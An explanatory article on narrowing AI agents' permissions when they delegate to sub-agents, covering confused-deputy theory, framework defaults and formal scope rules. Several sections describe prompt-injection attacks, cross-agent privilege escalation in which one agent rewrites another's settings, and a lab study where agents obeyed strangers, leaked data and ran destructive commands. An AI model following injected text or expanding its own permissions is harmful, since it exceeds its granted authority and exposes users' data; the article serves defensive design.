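# Privilege attenuation when AI agents delegate to sub-agents

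## Delegation, permissions and the case for narrowing them

Privilege attenuation is the rule that when one AI agent delegates work to another, the receiving agent gets no more permissions than the delegating agent has, and ideally only those its part of the task needs. Operating-system researchers worked out most of the vocabulary for this idea decades ago. The idea matters again because a person who gives an agent a task may now start a chain of programs, each of which could in principle use all of that person's permissions.

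### How a task reaches a tool

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions or services that can read or change something outside the model, such as a file store or a mail server. In the loop that *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes, the model produces a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, other software runs the operation, and the result is added to the text from which the model chooses its next step. For a larger task, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the work and gives parts of it to sub-agents, which may delegate again. The sequence from the person to the agent that finally acts is the delegation chain, and each step in it is a hop.

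In conventional distributed software, programmers specify in code which component calls which. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent system puts together its sequence of calls as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. Permissions are therefore hard to set, because nobody can list in advance exactly which files a task will need. Broad permissions are risky because strangers may have written some of that text and hidden instructions in it that the agent will follow, which is called prompt injection.

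Suppose Maria may read and write all of her company's files, the search index included, and may send mail to anyone. She asks an agent to summarise the third-quarter report and mail the summary to one colleague. The orchestrator needs the report, the previous quarter's report for comparison, the index and a way to mail that colleague. It gives a research agent the job of finding the important figures, and the research agent gives a reading agent the job of extracting them from the report. A sensible division of permissions looks like this:

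| Principal | May read | May search | May write | May mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | all company files | the index | all company files | anyone |
| Orchestrator | second- and third-quarter reports | the index | nothing | one colleague |
| Research agent | third-quarter report | the index | nothing | nobody |
| Reading agent | third-quarter report | nothing | nothing | nobody |

Each row describes a principal, a person, organisation, agent or service whose permissions can be stated and checked. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which set out much of this vocabulary, also calls the principal the unit of accountability. A permission is an action on a resource that a principal may request directly. A scope is the set of permissions, with their limits, that one principal holds for one task, so the table shows four scopes. A token is a digitally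 protected record of a scope, which an agent presents when it requests an action. The enforcement point is the component outside the model that permits or refuses each tool call. If the reading agent asks to send mail, the enforcement point refuses, whatever led the model to make the request.

Enforcing permissions outside the model matters because an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only more text to the model, which may not follow it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, accept that training reduces how often models propose unauthorised actions. But because training doesn't guarantee compliance, they conclude that a model's output should be only an input to the authorization decision.

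The same review arranges the principals in a hierarchy of five layers. Human users, at layer 0, are the source of legitimate authority. Layer 1 is the operator, the organisation that configures the agent, chooses its tools and provides its credentials. The orchestrator is layer 2, sub-agents are layer 3, and the tool endpoints that carry out the operations are layer 4. Maria's employer belongs at layer 1, separate from Maria, because she may ask for something that company policy prohibits, and the company may have connected tools that she has no right to use. The layers show the order of authority, but delegation doesn't have to follow a fixed path of five steps, since it can branch and merge.

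In this scheme, a tool endpoint such as a mailbox is both something an agent needs permission to read and a source of text that other people wrote. Surapani and colleagues therefore use separate graphs to track who passed authority to whom and where content came from and can go. In Maria's case, permissions pass down the chain from her to the reading agent, while the report's text passes back up the chain and out through the mail tool. Attenuation governs the flow of authority, but the flow of content needs other controls.

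### Permission and authority

The table lists what each principal may request directly, but not everything a principal can cause. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with an example in which Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob has the authority to read the file despite lacking permission, because authority covers every effect a principal can cause, including effects through others. In a mailing-list discussion of the two terms, Alan Karp (2026) gives the example of a caller who has permission to invoke a service and therefore has authority over the database that the service updates on request.

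Permissions are recorded at any given moment, while authority also depends on how every program along the way behaves. The reading agent has no permission to send mail, but the research agent passes the reading agent's findings to the orchestrator, which writes them into the summary sent to the colleague. The reading agent therefore has some authority over what the colleague reads, although no row of the table shows it. Writers use the word "authority" inconsistently. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, also from 2003, use it for a subject's ability to access a resource, and papers on agents often use it for whatever somebody has delegated.

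The oldest argument for narrow permissions is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder hold that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a privilege. Miller and Shapiro object that the principle could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously.

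The authority a program needs depends on the form of the request, as two Unix commands for copying a file show. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name, which requires all of the user's authority over files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The program needs access only to those two files, although on an ordinary Unix system it still runs with the user's full authority. Similarly, a research agent that receives only a file name needs broad read access to use it, whereas one that also receives a token for that single file does not.

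Attenuation alone is a weaker requirement than least privilege. It only bars an agent from passing on a wider scope than its own, so an orchestrator that gives the research agent its whole scope still complies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses "privilege attenuation" for the stricter requirement that an agent that delegates further should pass on access only to the resources the sub-task requires.

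### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

On most computer systems, a program that runs under a user's account can use any of that account's permissions by naming a file and an operation. Permissions that are available to any code running under an identity are called ambient authority. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to pass. A person who walks through never chooses which right to use. An agent that runs under Maria's login has ambient authority over every file she can open.

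The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a named object. In the later systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a capability is a reference that both identifies an object and permits its use, so a program cannot refer to an object without also showing its right to use it.

The classic argument for capabilities is a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy tells it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about eleven years after the events, and calls his account nearly true. The company kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file there, (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output.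 The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL, and one user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler held the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

Nobody had broken a rule, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using for each file. A program becomes a confused deputy in this way when a party that lacks its legitimate permissions leads it to use them on that party's behalf.

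Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse names in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler for every new one. The company added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's own solution gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file and has the user supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it.

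The compiler's licence covered a whole directory, though the compiler needed only one file there, (SYSX)STAT. A licence for that file alone would have saved the billing records. But a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT for the debugging output and destroyed the statistics, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. Narrowing permissions limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but preventing the confusion requires linking each permission to the purpose for which the program holds it. Retellings often lose this point because they simplify the story, as Miller and colleagues say their own version does, by giving the compiler permission to write to the billing file itself.

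A sub-agent with inherited permissions is the same sort of deputy, except that the misleading request can arrive inside an ordinary document.

### Identity, record and reduction

Systems that manage agents are often presented as controlling delegation when they provide something related, such as authentication, which establishes who is making a request. A mail server can use authentication to verify that a message comes from the reading agent rather than an impostor, but a correctly identified agent can still have far too much permission.

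Recording the delegation chain shows on whose behalf an agent acts, which is separate from narrowing its permissions. OAuth, the family of standards through which one application obtains limited access to a user's account at another, already has a format for this record. As Muruaga explains, its token-exchange extension can list the chain of acting parties inside the token and restrict who may act for whom. It does not make infrastructure compute a smaller scope at each hop. If the reading agent held all of Maria's permissions and mailed the payroll to a stranger, the log could correctly show every hop from Maria to the reading agent without preventing the leak.

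Only the third measure, reducing what the next agent may do, is attenuation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which the agent "speaks for" the person without constraints, from scoped delegation with attenuation, in which it may use only a subset of the actions or resources open to its delegator. Both can have flawless identity checks and complete records. Attenuation depends on those two measures, since an enforcement point must identify the requesting agent before it can apply that agent's scope.

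### What narrowing buys and what it costs

Suppose the third-quarter report includes a page from an outside supplier, in which somebody has hidden an instruction to find the salary files and mail them to an unknown address. A reading agent with Maria's permissions could carry out the whole instruction. With the scope in the table, it cannot search, open the salary files or mail anyone. It can still misreport the figures in the one file it can read, or return the hidden instruction as a finding. This may mislead the agents above it, but even the orchestrator can reach only two reports and one recipient. The same limits apply to a reading agent that malfunctions without an attack.

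Muruaga argues more generally that designers should assume some component will fail or be compromised by an attacker, and that an agent without an outside communication tool cannot be induced to send documents out, whatever text reaches it. This is true of the agent's permissions, but because authority differs from permission, keeping the documents inside also requires that no other agent forwards what the first one returns, or that the forwarding agent is itself narrowly limited. The setup in the table meets that condition only because the orchestrator may mail just one colleague. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions at each delegation step and checking authorization again at every privileged action.

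A scope can be too narrow for the work. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a dilemma in which agents that inherit the person's full authority violate least privilege, while agents that work only under their own service identities may be unable to finish the job. In Maria's case, the report might refer to an appendix in a separate file. None of the reading agent, the research agent and the orchestrator can open it, so somebody has to ask Maria or send a summary that leaves out the appendix. This is likely to happen often because, as Zhou and Zhang note, an agent may discover which resource it needs only after seeing intermediate results.

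Hardy ran into this problem at Tymshare, where each new restriction on opening files "broke other legitimate programs". At least one study has measured it for agents. Muruaga ran 949 combinations of a legitimate task and an injected attack from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents. With the full protection system on, utility was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 lower in the other. That system applies six checks, including limits on combinations of actions, so the figures do not isolate the effect of narrow scopes.

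Refusals caused by narrow permissions can also lead people to grant broader ones, which undoes the protection. Agents are useful because they can change course, and Surapani and colleagues observe that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Users who are frequently asked for fresh approval also tire of the requests and grant broad, lasting permission instead.

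## What agent systems pass on to sub-agents, and what goes wrong

In the third-quarter report example, someone had already chosen a suitable scope for each agent. Most developers start from a framework, the software that runs the agents and connects them to tools, and the framework determines which privileges a sub-agent starts with. In several widely used systems, a sub-agent starts with most or all of its parent's privileges. Full inheritance still counts as attenuation, but it leaves all the narrowing to the developer.

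### Default tools and permissions

The table shows the starting position in four systems, according to their makers' documentation.

| System | Date of documentation | Tools a sub-agent starts with | Conversation it starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026, releases up to 2.1.304 | nearly all of the main agent's | a new one, except for forks |
| OpenAI Responses API, multi-agent beta | November 2026 | every tool in the request | as much as the parent model chooses |
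| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoffs | February 2026 | its own list | the whole history |
| LangChain Deep Agents | May and June 2026 | file tools, for the general-purpose sub-agent | a new one |

Claude Code is a coding agent that can read and edit files, run commands and connect to outside services. Many of those connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving agents access to tools provided by separate programs called MCP servers. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the file that defines a sub-agent needs only a name and a description. If the developer doesn't list any tools, the sub-agent inherits the main agent's tools, with two exceptions. Claude Code withholds a few tools, mostly for managing the main conversation, such as the one for asking the user a question. It also gives fewer built-in tools to sub-agents that run in the background, which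 is the default, but they can still write files, run shell commands and fetch web pages, and they keep every MCP tool. In August 2025, Anthropic already described sub-agents as inheriting all tools from the main thread, including MCP tools.

Suppose Maria's files and mail were connected to Claude Code and she gave it her task. If the reading agent's definition left out the list of tools, the agent could mail anyone Maria could, subject to the session's approval prompts. A developer can prevent this by listing only the tool for reading files. The agent can still read every file that the session can, because the list selects tools and not the files they act on. To limit the arguments that one sub-agent can pass to a tool, the developer has to attach a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can block the call. Anthropic's example is a script that lets a sub-agent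 query a database but rejects commands that would change it. Rules in the settings can also block particular commands, but they apply to the whole session.

Careful definitions can also be bypassed without any attack. The model decides when to delegate and to which sub-agent, and Claude Code includes a general-purpose sub-agent with every tool available to sub-agents. Anthropic explains that in applications built with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit based on Claude Code, the model can start this sub-agent even if the developer hasn't defined any sub-agents. A developer who has restricted the reading agent's tools therefore also needs to disable the general-purpose sub-agent, or the model may choose it instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deep Agent* describes a similar arrangement in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, with read-only sub-agents for research and planning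 and a general one that inherits the parent's tools.

Some settings in Claude Code let a sub-agent do more than its parent. A sub-agent's definition can connect it to an MCP server that the main conversation cannot use. The definition can also select a looser approval mode, so that the sub-agent edits files in the working directory without asking while the main agent must ask each time. Claude Code prevents the extreme case, in which a sub-agent skips permission prompts when its parent doesn't, but Anthropic says this protection began only with version 2.1.267.

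The person who wrote the definition granted these extras, so the main agent hasn't passed on anything it lacked, but it does gain authority through them. An injected instruction can mislead the main agent into asking the better-equipped sub-agent to do what the main agent cannot, which makes the sub-agent a confused deputy. A stranger may also have written the definition, because a project's definitions are stored with its code. Since version 2.1.238, Claude Code has required the user to trust a folder before a definition in it can start its own MCP server.

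Narrowing can also fail in the other direction. If the main agent runs in a mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code ignores a stricter mode in the sub-agent's definition. If Maria answers a background sub-agent's request with an approval that lasts for the session, Claude Code also applies that approval to the main conversation, though she may have meant to trust only that sub-agent with that one job.

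OpenAI's multi-agent beta lets a model create a tree of sub-agents within one request to the Responses API, the interface through which developers call OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, every agent in the tree has the tools configured for the request, so sub-agents don't start with fewer tools than the agent that created them. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the tree's depth, whereas Claude Code by default allows sub-agents only three layers below the main conversation.

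A developer can still add a permission check in their own application, which runs any developer-defined function that an agent calls. Each call carries the name of the agent that made it, such as `/root/reviewer/tester`, so the application could refuse to send mail for any agent except the root. But the parent model chooses the last part of a sub-agent's name when it creates one. If the application gives extra permissions to any agent called "mailer", a misled model could easily obtain them by giving a sub-agent that name. The application also cannot check whether the delegated task justifies the call, because it receives messages between agents only in encrypted form.

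Deep Agents, a framework from the software company LangChain, automatically adds a general-purpose sub-agent that has tools for working with files by default. A sub-agent inherits the main agent's rules on which tools need human approval, but a developer can override them with a setting on the sub-agent. As in Claude Code, the override can tighten or loosen the rules.

### Conversation history and shared state

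A sub-agent's starting text affects what it can disclose. If Maria had discussed salaries with the orchestrator before asking for the summary, a sub-agent that received the whole conversation could disclose those salaries even if it had no permission to open payroll files. The text may also contain an injected instruction from something an earlier agent read.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has this problem in handoffs, where one agent transfers the conversation to another. The receiving agent sees the entire history unless the developer supplies a filter, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. OpenAI provides ready-made filters, including one that removes earlier tool calls. According to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, Inspect also passes on the full message history at a handoff, except for system messages, which are standing instructions written for a particular agent.

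Claude Code and LangChain start most sub-agents with a clean conversation. In the Claude Agent SDK, the only text the parent itself passes to an ordinary sub-agent is the prompt describing the task. The exception is a fork, a sub-agent that copies the conversation so far. A fork in Claude Code also gets exactly the same tools as its parent, without the two reductions that apply to other sub-agents. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.302 the model can start forks in a developer's application without any configuration.

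Agent systems give sub-agents clean conversations mainly to save space, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. LangChain's *Subagents* presents them as a way to prevent "context bloat". A clean conversation also reduces the information a sub-agent starts with, but a sub-agent with a tool that reads every file can soon retrieve the rest.

Data can also pass between agents outside the conversation. The JavaScript version of OpenAI's Agents SDK has a context object where an application can store user details or components that fetch data. The SDK doesn't send this object to the model, but the code behind the model's tools can access it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Context Management* described nested agents as sharing the object and its record of approvals by default. If the object holds a connection with Maria's full access to the file store, the reading agent's tools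 can use that connection too, even if the agent has few tools.

Google's Agent Development Kit similarly passes the same context object to agents that run one after another, and they exchange results through shared state, according to Google's April 2026 documentation. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* includes the principle that each sub-agent sees only the minimum context it needs. This principle applies to the text shown to a model for each call, which Google separates from stored state. A developer who relies on it to protect confidential data still has to check what the tools can retrieve from storage.

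### Forwarding a token to another service

Agents within one framework often share logged-in connections. In Claude Code, a sub-agent whose definition names an existing MCP server uses the parent session's connection to it, so the server can't tell the two agents apart by login. Separate services can't share a connection like this, so a service that calls another has to present its own token or forward the one it received.

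The November 2025 revision of the MCP authorization specification requires a server to accept only tokens issued for its own use and prohibits it from passing a client's token on to another service. If the server that handles Maria's mail also needs her files, it must get a second token from the issuer that the file store trusts. This prevents a server from reusing a token somewhere its issuer never intended, and it helps the file store distinguish the mail server's requests from Maria's.

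The second token can still be broader than the first despite the prohibition. Maria's agent might present a token that only permits mail to one colleague, while the mail server uses its own token with access to every file in the company. Each token would be valid for its recipient. Under the specification, authorization is optional, and servers that run on the user's own machine should take their credentials from the local environment, where the user's full permissions are often available.

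The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers requests between agents that different organisations may have built. Each agent publishes the forms of authentication it accepts, callers obtain credentials outside the protocol, and the receiving agent decides what each caller may do. An agent can pause a task to ask for further authorisation. The protocol does not specify how an agent that delegates further should produce a token with fewer permissions for the next agent. Token exchange can provide one if the issuer works out the reduced scope.

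### Agents that change each other's settings

Coding agents usually store their settings in ordinary files, including the list of actions they may take without approval. If an agent can write to its own settings, an injected instruction can lead it to remove its restrictions. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found this flaw in GitHub Copilot, AWS Kiro and a few other products. He then showed in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red, 2025) that a compromised agent could rewrite the settings of a different agent on the same machine. This gives the second agent new abilities, and it can then rewrite the first agent's settings in the same way.

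Willison (2025) points out in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that well-designed agents could by then no longer change their own settings, but that this does not help if another agent on the machine can change them. David Kaplan found the same route independently and learned of Rehberger's work only afterwards. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (2026) still considered it effective in March 2026, despite improvements in agents' self-protection.

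The two agents in this attack run under one user's account and share its ambient authority over files. The first agent can write to the file that sets the second agent's permissions, so it can change what the second agent may do. Neither agent has delegated anything to the other, so rules that cover only delegation would miss the attack. An enforcement point that confined the first agent's writes to the project folder would stop it, provided every agent's settings were stored elsewhere.

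The same weakness affects delegation when sub-agents can write files. A parent might correctly give a sub-agent fewer tools than it has, but if that sub-agent can edit the definitions the framework uses to create sub-agents, it can give the next sub-agent the tools the parent withheld. Claude Code picks up a changed definition within a few seconds and uses it for the next delegation. Files that define permissions therefore need protection from every agent whose permissions they define and from neighbouring agents.

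### Low success rates and repeated attempts

These attacks usually begin with a prompt injection, which models have become better at resisting. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, collected about 272,000 injection attacks against 13 models in a public competition. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model.

An attacker who can send many messages needs only one to work. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 8.5%, the attacker has a better than even chance after eight attempts. When *p* is 0.5%, the chance is about 39% after 100 attempts and just above 50% after 139.

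Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from failures may do better than the formula predicts, and one who repeats a message that the model reliably rejects will do worse. The rates also come from people who were trying to break the models, so they don't measure how often an ordinary document will mislead an agent. Still, even the most resistant model in the competition sometimes failed, and an agent that reads incoming mail gives strangers many chances to attack it.

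Delegation makes the risk harder to judge because several agents may read the same hidden instruction or a summary that repeats it. A second agent might notice what the first missed, or it might trust the text more because another agent reported it. Claude Code tries to counter this added trust by scanning a sub-agent's final report before the main agent reads it. The scan marks or neutralizes text that imitates the system's own messages, and a header states that the report carries no authority from the user. Anthropic cautions that the scan does not judge whether content is malicious and does not replace restrictions on what a sub-agent can access.

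An agent's permissions affect how much an attack can do once it has overcome the model's resistance. To test permissions separately from resistance, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's sequence of actions, after its first legitimate call, as if the model had already been fooled. In AgentDojo's four domains, between 75% and 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded without his protection system, and none did with it. Neither this result nor his utility figures separate the effect of narrow scopes from that of the system's other checks.

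### What the public record contains

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, included "Identity and Privilege Abuse" in its December 2025 list of risks for agentic applications. One of its examples is a manager agent that gives its full access to a worker agent with a narrow job. The list is based on expert judgement about what can go wrong and gives little indication of how often this happens.

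Incidents cited to support such warnings often involve only one agent. In 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose data it had access to, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers. The case is good evidence that an assistant that reads untrusted mail should not also have broad access to confidential data. But no agent had delegated to another, so the case cannot show what narrower delegation would have prevented.

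*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports a more varied set of failures from an exploratory test of agents that had email accounts, chat access, file systems and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks in a live laboratory environment, both as ordinary users and as attackers. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

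Those cases show that agents with broad permissions can misuse them in realistic conditions, including on behalf of people with no authority to instruct them. But the cases were chosen as representative examples and do not measure how often such failures happen. An unsafe practice can also spread between agents without permissions spreading with it. One agent can persuade another to misuse access the second already has, and a check on delegated scopes would not detect this.

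There is little evidence of harm from un-narrowed delegation itself. Rehberger and Kaplan demonstrated an attack between neighbouring agents, EchoLeak affected a single assistant, and the laboratory study mixed many causes. None of this work documents an organisation that suffered a loss because an orchestrator gave a sub-agent more privilege than its task required, or measures how often orchestrators do this.

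Few such cases may have occurred, but they would also be hard to recognise. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace an agent's action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. When a sub-agent shares its parent's login, the service it damages may record only the login. Full inheritance also makes the two kinds of failure look alike. A sub-agent with exactly its parent's permissions can do only what the parent could have done alone, so an investigator may reasonably attribute a harmful action to ordinary prompt injection. To identify the delegation as a cause, the investigator would have to work out which permissions the sub-agent's task needed and whether granting only those would have blocked the action.

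## The formal rule that permissions may only shrink

Full inheritance complies with attenuation because the formal rule sets only an upper limit on a sub-agent's permissions. If C(*p*) is the set of permissions that a principal *p* holds for a task, then whenever a parent delegates to a child,

C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to". The child may make only requests that the parent could have made itself.

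The comparison is between what the permissions allow, regardless of their wording. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, gives the example that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". Comparing the two phrases letter by letter would not reveal this, so each system has to define how it compares scopes.

### From one hop to a whole chain

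The rule covers a single delegation, but by induction it keeps every agent in a chain of any length within the first grant. Let *G* be that grant, the scope that the person gives to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's scope is *G* itself. If an agent whose scope is contained in *G* delegates to another agent, the rule requires the new agent's scope to be contained in its delegator's, and therefore in *G*. If the chain branches, the same argument applies to each branch, so the combined permissions of all the agents also lie within *G*.

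The argument applies when a component outside the model checks every delegation and agents get permissions only by delegation. If a sub-agent needs a permission its parent lacks, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires a new grant from an independent authority, which is not treated as a delegation from the parent. A Claude Code definition that connects a sub-agent to an extra MCP server is such a grant, so the proof has to start again from the sub-agent's new permissions.

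The argument also compares scopes only at the moment of delegation. If Maria withdrew the orchestrator's access to the third-quarter report after the reading agent had received access, the reading agent would hold a permission that its parent lacked. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), a permission checker for agents that delegate, therefore adds a condition: every grant in the chain, back to the user's own, must still be active when the agent acts.

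Even when permissions shrink at each step of a delegation chain, an agent's permissions can still grow over time. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that acquire new tools and memories while they work. Its scheme fixes a ceiling *B* when the user makes the grant. The system may later propose other permissions for the agent, but it activates only those in *B*. The active permissions can shrink at any time and can expand again if the agent meets stated evidence conditions, such as passing tests, but only a new grant from the user can replace *B*.

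### Equal or strictly narrower

Researchers have not settled on a single version of the rule. Surapani and colleagues caution that narrowing permissions at every hop is a design intuition shared by a few early sources. *Intelligent AI Delegation* has one of the stricter versions, which limits the sub-agent to a "strict subset" of resources and bars an agent from passing on its full set of authorities. In mathematics, a strict subset never equals the whole set, though the phrase might only mean "no more than the sub-task requires" here. The ban on passing on the full set excludes equality under either reading.

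That ban causes trouble when an orchestrator hands its entire task to a specialist, because the specialist needs every permission the orchestrator needed and a strict rule would remove one. Developers could get round this by giving the orchestrator a spare permission to discard, but then the orchestrator would have more access than it needs. A strict rule also limits the length of the delegation chain. The orchestrator in Maria's example has four permissions (to read each of two reports, to search the index and to mail one colleague), so an agent would have none after at most four hops.

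Tran-Truong and colleagues avoid the problem by counting hops separately. In their system, a grant lists a purpose, the labels of the data its holder may handle, the permitted operations and destinations, and the remaining delegation depth. A child's purpose must be the same as its parent's or a subdivision of it. Its labels, operations and destinations may equal its parent's, but its depth must be smaller. A grant with depth 2 can therefore produce a child with depth 1 or 0, and a holder with depth 0 cannot delegate. Because its depth is smaller, every child grant is strictly smaller than its parent, even when the permissions needed for the work pass on unchanged.

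### Intersecting scopes at each hop

Muruaga turns the rule into a calculation. A scope has four parts: *R*, the permitted resources; *A*, the permitted types of action; *D*, the permitted classes of data; and *X*, pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. Two scopes combine as follows:

(*R*₁, *A*₁, *D*₁, *X*₁) ⊓ (*R*₂, *A*₂, *D*₂, *X*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

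The sign ∩ means everything that is in both sets, and ∪ means everything that is in either. At each hop, infrastructure outside the model combines the delegator's scope with a scope defined for the new agent's role. The table shows this for Maria's task, using invented role scopes.

| Part | Maria | Orchestrator's role | Orchestrator receives | Research role | Research agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
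| Resources | all company files, index, mail to anyone | two reports, index, mail to one colleague | two reports, index, mail to one colleague | third-quarter report, index, a news site | third-quarter report, index |
| Actions | read, search, write, mail inside, mail outside | read, search, mail inside | read, search, mail inside | read, search, fetch web pages | read, search |
| Data classes | public, internal, personnel | internal | internal | public, internal | internal |
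| Prohibited pairs | read + mail outside | none | read + mail outside | read + fetch web pages | both pairs |

The research role includes a news site and the ability to fetch web pages. The research agent receives neither because the orchestrator has neither, and a role definition cannot add permissions that the delegating agent lacks. Prohibited pairs remove permissions, so the calculation must keep every pair that either side lists. If it kept only the pairs that both sides list, it would drop Maria's, because the orchestrator's role lists none. In this case neither pair affects the research agent, because it can no longer mail anyone or fetch pages.

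An intersection can never break the subset rule, but it can leave a sub-agent without a permission it needs. The research agent's loss of access to the news site might go unnoticed until a request fails mid-task. Tran-Truong and colleagues instead have the checker reject the delegation. In their example, an orchestrator summarising a contract is allowed to send results to the user and to an internal destination. If it tries to create a formatting agent that can also send data to an outside web address, the checker refuses before the formatting agent starts. This reveals the problem immediately, but the delegator has to correct its request before any work can proceed.

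The last agent's scope contains only the permissions common to the person's scope and the role scopes of every agent along the way, regardless of the order in which the scopes are combined. An orchestrator must therefore hold every permission that any agent below it will need. Even if Maria's orchestrator only planned the work and never opened a report, it would need permission to read the third-quarter report so that it could pass that permission to the research agent. This tends to keep the orchestrator's scope broad, and the orchestrator also reads what all the other agents send back.

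The enforcement point in Muruaga's system checks the resource, the action type and the data class separately, so a scope cannot limit an action to particular resources. If the orchestrator had to save its summary in a drafts file, its scope would include the drafts file and the two reports as resources, and reading and writing as actions. The scope would then also allow it to overwrite the reports. Whoever starts the session can prevent this by adding a map from each action type to the resources it may affect, but the map is an optional part of a separate statement of the task's intent.

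### The monotonicity theorem and its budget

Narrower scopes should mean that a compromised agent can do less harm. Muruaga makes this claim precise with a score between 0 and 1 for each resource, called its blast score, which estimates the damage that misuse could cause. By default, 40% of the score depends on how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% on how hard the damage is to reverse and 20% on how sensitive the data is. Muruaga's illustrative values include 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer's personal record. Each agent also has a ceiling on the total it may use up. Its maximal blast radius is the set

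BR(*p*) = { *r* in *R*(*p*) : blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling(*p*) − consumed(*p*) },

which contains the resources in its scope that it can still afford. The theorem, called Blast Radius Monotonicity, states that BR(child) ⊆ BR(parent) at every hop.

The proof first uses the intersection of scopes, which ensures that the child's resources are among its parent's. Ceilings cannot rise along the chain and consumption cannot fall, so the child has no more budget left than its parent. The parent therefore has enough budget for any resource that the child has enough budget for. This holds at each hop, so by induction it holds for the whole chain.

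The claim that consumption cannot fall requires a sub-agent to inherit what its parent has already consumed. Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 1.0 and its scope also includes a customer record that scores 0.72. It reads the second-quarter report, which scores 0.40, so it has 0.60 left and can no longer open the record. If a sub-agent started with zero consumption and the same ceiling, it could open the record that its parent could not. A misled orchestrator could then renew its budget at any time by creating another sub-agent. A sub-agent that inherits the 0.40 has at most 0.60 left, so it cannot open the record either.

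Inheriting consumption at creation is not quite enough. If the orchestrator keeps spending afterwards, it may end up with less left than the child, unless the system also charges that spending to the child. The theorem also covers only a single chain, so it does not limit what several children spend together. Under a ceiling of 1.0, two research agents that each inherit 0.40 of consumption could each spend the remaining 0.60, bringing the total to 1.6. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of children running at the same time add up to no more than their parent has left, and that the system update the account in a single indivisible step so that two children cannot claim the same remainder.

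The theorem allows the bound to stay the same from one hop to the next, but by default the system multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each hop. Muruaga describes the bound as strictly decreasing under this setting. The ceiling does shrink, but the set of resources an agent can read may stay the same. If the orchestrator has read nothing yet, its ceiling of 1.0 and its child's ceiling of 0.70 both allow a report that scores 0.40. If the orchestrator has already read one such report, the child has only 0.30 left and cannot read the third-quarter report. With these illustrative scores, the default would stop Maria's task at the research agent only because the orchestrator had read the comparison figures first.

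### What the chain tests add

A proof about scopes and budgets does not establish that a program calculates them correctly. For example, a programmer might forget to copy the consumed budget to a child, and the software would then fail to meet the theorem's conditions. Muruaga tested a Python implementation on 99 artificial delegation chains of two to eight hops. The system was supposed to permit the action in 23 of them and refuse it in 76. The chains included attempts to widen a scope, exhaust a budget or use an expired grant, and some cut off the system's log mid-session. All 99 had the expected outcome.

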